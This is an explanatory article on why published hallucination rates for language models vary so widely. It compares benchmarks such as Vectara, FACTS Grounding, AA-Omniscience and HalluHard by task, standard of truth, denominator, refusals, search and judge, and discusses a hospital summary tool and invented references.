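Published hallucination rates run from about 1% to over 90%, and they can differ widely even for the same model. OpenAI measured a rate of roughly 1% to 4% for GPT-5-thinking, while Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) measured 64.8% in *HalluHard*, both without web search.

Both figures could be right. OpenAI's tests asked for biographies and for long answers about concepts and objects, and the web covers most such subjects thoroughly. HalluHard's questions concern law, academic research, medical guidelines and programming, and many need obscure details. In the first three fields, the model must also cite a source for every factual claim, and a claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. A true statement that cites the wrong paper would therefore fail, although it would probably pass a test that checks only for truth.

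### Six questions to ask about a rate

1. *What did the test ask for?* Summarising a supplied article usually gives a model less room to invent than answering obscure questions from memory.
2. *What was the standard of truth?* It could be a supplied document, a reference answer, the web or the source that the model cited.
3. *What is the denominator?* The same errors give different rates as a share of outputs, of claims, or of questions that the model failed to answer correctly.
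4. *Did refusals count?* A model that often declines to answer can have a low hallucination rate and still be little help.
5. *Could the model search?* Search can supply missing facts, so rates with and without it aren't comparable.
6. *Who or what judged?* A judge model makes its own mistakes, and few published rates correct for them.

The third question causes the most confusion. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 short questions (the counts are invented):

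| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 600 | 950 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 30 |
| Declined | 360 | 20 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 4% | 3% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 10% | 60% |

The bold model gives fewer wrong answers, but its rate by the second calculation is six times the other model's. The first rate measures how often users will get a false answer to a question, and the second measures how often the model answers anyway when it can't answer correctly. The second rate matters in rewriting because the source often lacks a detail that the request seems to need, such as the time the clinic's reminders go out.

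### Four common tests

Vectara, a company that sells software for working with documents, ranks models by how often their summaries contain something the article doesn't support. Google DeepMind's test, which *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) introduced, asks for long answers based on a supplied document. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) consists of short factual questions. HalluHard uses conversations of three turns. Their answers to the six questions are very different:

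| | Vectara | FACTS Grounding | AA-Omniscience | HalluHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise an article | Meet a request using a document | Answer a short question | Answer open-ended questions, with citations |
| Standard of truth | The article | The document | A reference answer | The cited source, or for programming, whether the code's packages and functions exist |
| Denominator | Summaries | Responses | Questions not answered correctly | Claims, or responses for programming |
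| Refusals | Reported separately | Fail, because they don't meet the request | Lower the rate | Mostly drop out, because they contain no claims |
| Search | Not needed | Not needed | No | Tested with and without |
| Judge | Vectara's own detector | Three judge models at launch | A grading model | GPT-5-mini, with web search |

### Summaries and supplied documents

Vectara does not publish its articles, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on them. According to Plushcap's *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*, the collection grew from 1,000 articles to more than 7,700, including longer and more complex ones, because the best models' scores had become too close together. A rate from the old collection therefore can't be compared with one from the new.

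Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, lists rates from the July 2026 update, including 7% for GPT 5.4 and 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an older and generally weaker model, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean a more capable model. One possible reason is that a model that draws connections between facts has more chances to make mistakes than one that stays close to the wording of the article it is summarizing. A summary that only repeated the article's first sentence would contain no hallucinations, however much it left out.

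The judge is HHEM-2.3, Vectara's own detector, according to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*. Tamber and colleagues wrote in 2025 that both trained detectors and judge models still struggled to identify hallucinations, so a gap of a point or two between models could easily come from the detector's errors.

FACTS Grounding makes it harder to score well by writing very little. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) explains that judges first check whether a response is eligible, meaning that it properly addresses the request, and then whether the document supports it. The 1,719 examples cover fields such as medicine, law and finance, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. The benchmark excludes tasks that need creativity, mathematics or complex reasoning.

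In December 2025, GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 62.1%, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, a lightly edited AI-written summary. These are success rates, and subtracting them from 100 doesn't give hallucination rates, because some responses may have failed the first check without inventing anything.

Older scores are also a poor basis for comparison. Gemini 2.0 Flash led the original leaderboard with 83.6%, well above the later score of the much newer Gemini 3 Pro. Stricter judging seems a more likely explanation than Google's models becoming that much worse at using documents, since the original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now several generations old.

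The grounding test is now one of four in a larger suite. The suite's overall score, the FACTS Score, is the average accuracy on grounding, answering from memory, answering with search, and answering questions about images. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) recommends looking at the four separately, which suits someone testing a rewriting tool, who has little use for a score that depends partly on images. A model can lose accuracy by failing to answer as well as by stating something false, so when Hacks/Hackers reported that the best models "get facts wrong about one-third of the time", that third could include unanswered questions.

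### Short factual questions

Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, defines AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate as

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so this is the second calculation from the invented example. In early November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%, both on their high settings. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, answering 68% of all questions correctly.

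Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score that rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones. A score of zero means equal numbers of each, so the score should be the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of questions correctly and had a net score of 46, which implies that it answered about 22% wrongly. Its hallucination rate was therefore nearly 70%, because it gave wrong answers to about 22 of every 32 questions it didn't get right.

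Carbon's accuracy can be worked out in the same way. If a is the share correct, then

a − 0.11 × (1 − a) = 0.54

so a is about 0.59, and about 5% of all its answers were wrong. Claude knew more of the answers, but Carbon was much more likely to hold back when it didn't know. For adding background to an article, a tester might prefer the model that knows more and then check its claims by searching. For expanding private notes, where no amount of general knowledge can supply the missing details, Carbon's caution looks more useful. Neither model's score shows whether it would be equally cautious when asked to make a text longer.

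News reports often leave out the denominator of a hallucination rate. Voss wrote that Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time" and that this was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. The rate covers only the questions Carbon did not answer correctly, which are at most 55% of the total, so it hallucinated on no more than 2.3% of all questions. The 4.2% also seems to come from a different setting of the model, since the high setting had a rate of 11%.

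Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with low reasoning effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. A published rate is hard to apply to a product if its source doesn't give the setting.

Benchmark questions also change. When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) launched, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Version 1.1, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so most models' net scores fell although the models hadn't changed. There is little sign that models had memorised the published questions, since net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

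### Open-ended questions with citations

HalluHard comes closer to how people use chatbots. Each conversation starts from one of 950 questions, and another model writes two follow-ups based on the replies so far. For the law, research and medical questions, Fan and colleagues sampled five claims from each reply and had a judge model find the cited source and read the relevant parts. For programming, they counted a whole reply as hallucinated if it used a package or function that doesn't exist. The average across the four fields therefore combines percentages of claims with a percentage of replies.

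The table shows hallucination rates for two of the strongest models in the original study, from February 2026:

| Model | Law | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

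Without search, GPT-5.2-thinking averaged 11 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5-thinking. Several stronger models have come out since, so these rates are probably too high for the best current ones.

Search greatly reduced hallucination rates on research and medical questions, but GPT's rate on legal questions and Claude's on programming rose slightly. Search also fixed faulty references much better than unsupported claims. On research questions, the share of GPT's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the cited source still failed to support 51.6% of the claims, down from 73.8%. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found.

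These errors can be small. For example, one model cited a real paper about SimpleQA, a collection of factual questions, and wrote that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper requires answers that don't change over time. A reader who only checked that the paper existed would have missed the mistake.

There is more evidence for this judge's accuracy than for most. Two postgraduate students checked more than 120 claims from ten replies to research questions. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of the decisions about whether a source supported a claim, and the judge agreed with their joint verdicts on 87.9%. The sample is small and comes from one field, and the judge is itself an OpenAI model. Errors in about 12% of verdicts could shift a hallucination rate by several percentage points, perhaps more than ten, but they can't explain the gap between 4% and 65%.

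Hallucination rates on the questions that required citations tended to rise over the conversation, partly because models reused their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first replies reappeared later. In programming, the rate tended to fall. Fan and colleagues attribute this to how those conversations start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function. That fits the idea that open-ended requests produce more errors, although the later requests also differed in other ways.

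### A hospital's summary tool

A benchmark gives every model the same requests, while a product's error rate also depends on its users' material and on what the software passes to the model. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes an August 2026 preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues about a tool that summarises patient records in a seven-hospital system. The researchers built a detector that split each summary into small units of content and checked them. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units in 671 summaries.

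The 11.79% is a share of units, and an average summary had about 60 units, so it had about seven flags. The share of summaries with at least one flag must be higher than 11.79%, and it could be close to 100% if the flags were spread evenly. A hospital that wants to know how often a doctor will open a faulty summary needs this per-summary share.

Yesil Science also writes that nearly one in eight facts "was fabricated", which overstates the evidence. The researchers compared the detector with physicians on five summaries, and the two disagreed on 9 of 295 units. If the other summaries were similar, the true rate would be nearer 9% if all nine were false alarms, or nearer 15% if all were misses. Five summaries are also too few to show how well the detector works for unusual patients.

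The tool used an average of only 5.8% of each patient's available notes, which Yesil Science calls cherry-picking. This figure isn't an omission rate, because medical records contain repeated information and a summary of one hospital stay may not need a note about a sprained ankle ten years earlier. It does show how much the tool could have missed, since the summary can't include an allergy recorded only in the other 94%.

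The researchers also had the tool summarise the same material again, and only 37.9% of the 385 pairs of summaries had the same meaning. Both summaries in a pair could be accurate if they selected different facts, but what a doctor learned would then depend partly on which one the tool produced. Of the clinicians surveyed, 97.8% found the tool easy to use, while 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little checking.

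### Fewer invented references

Invented references used to be one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. In a 2023 study, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. In November 2026, news outlets reported that the newest models hardly ever invent references. The reports drew on *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026), a Stanford study that repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference when given Walters and Wilder's prompts.

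Queen and Zou class a finding as "expired" when the trend across models falls to a fifth of the original effect or less. The finding that models invent references met that standard, as did 21 others. But a finding can expire even though some models still behave as before, and some of the 20 models still invented references. The findings on hallucinations in specialist fields and on invented software packages had weakened without expiring. A tester should therefore treat an old rate as out of date, but shouldn't assume that the new one is close to zero.

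Published work still contains invented references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that the 2025 papers contained 146,932 references to nonexistent works. This doesn't contradict the Stanford result, because authors in 2025 were using older models and a low rate can still produce a large total. A model that invented one reference in 200 would produce 50,000 fakes in ten million references.

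Yin's total also can't be converted into an error rate for any model, because it includes only the fake references that authors left in their papers. Neither study tests whether real references support the claims attached to them, and lack of support was by far the more common failure in HalluHard.

### What the headline rates leave out

None of the four headline measures tests whether an edited or expanded version of a user's own draft still says what its author meant. A model could top all four rankings and still delete "perhaps" from the clinic manager's note. Vectara's test is the closest to rewriting, but it covers only summaries and uses articles instead of personal drafts. FACTS Grounding would accept a response that played down a writer's doubts, as long as the document supported every sentence and the response met the request.

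A few newer tests come closer to measuring expansion. *HELM Arabic Enterprise* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2026) includes a task in which a model turns a short summary of the facts into a complete Arabic business article. A judge model scores faithfulness, which falls if the article adds numbers, dates, causes or business implications that the summary lacks, and completeness, the share of important facts that the article keeps. The leaderboard's main score averages this task with five others on finance and law, so readers interested in expansion need to look up the separate result. The faithfulness rule also counts true background as an error if it isn't in the summary, which suits a company statement better than a request to explain something to newcomers.

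The most direct evidence on expanding personal material comes from *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026), which compares an autobiography written by a model in 2025 with records of the person's life. To see whether newer models would do better, the audit gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 the same instructions and examples for 60 sampled days. The only specific material for each day was one quotation. Both models' entries failed verification for all 60 days, as bad a result as in 2025.

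This is an extreme case, because a single quotation can't support a full account of a day. The clinic manager's note would give a model much more to work with. The comparison with 2025 is also loose, because different people rated the old and new entries, and the original author had spent ten days working with a chatbot while the newer models got one attempt. Each day was judged only pass or fail, and the rate was already 100%, so the results can't show whether the newer models invented less per entry.
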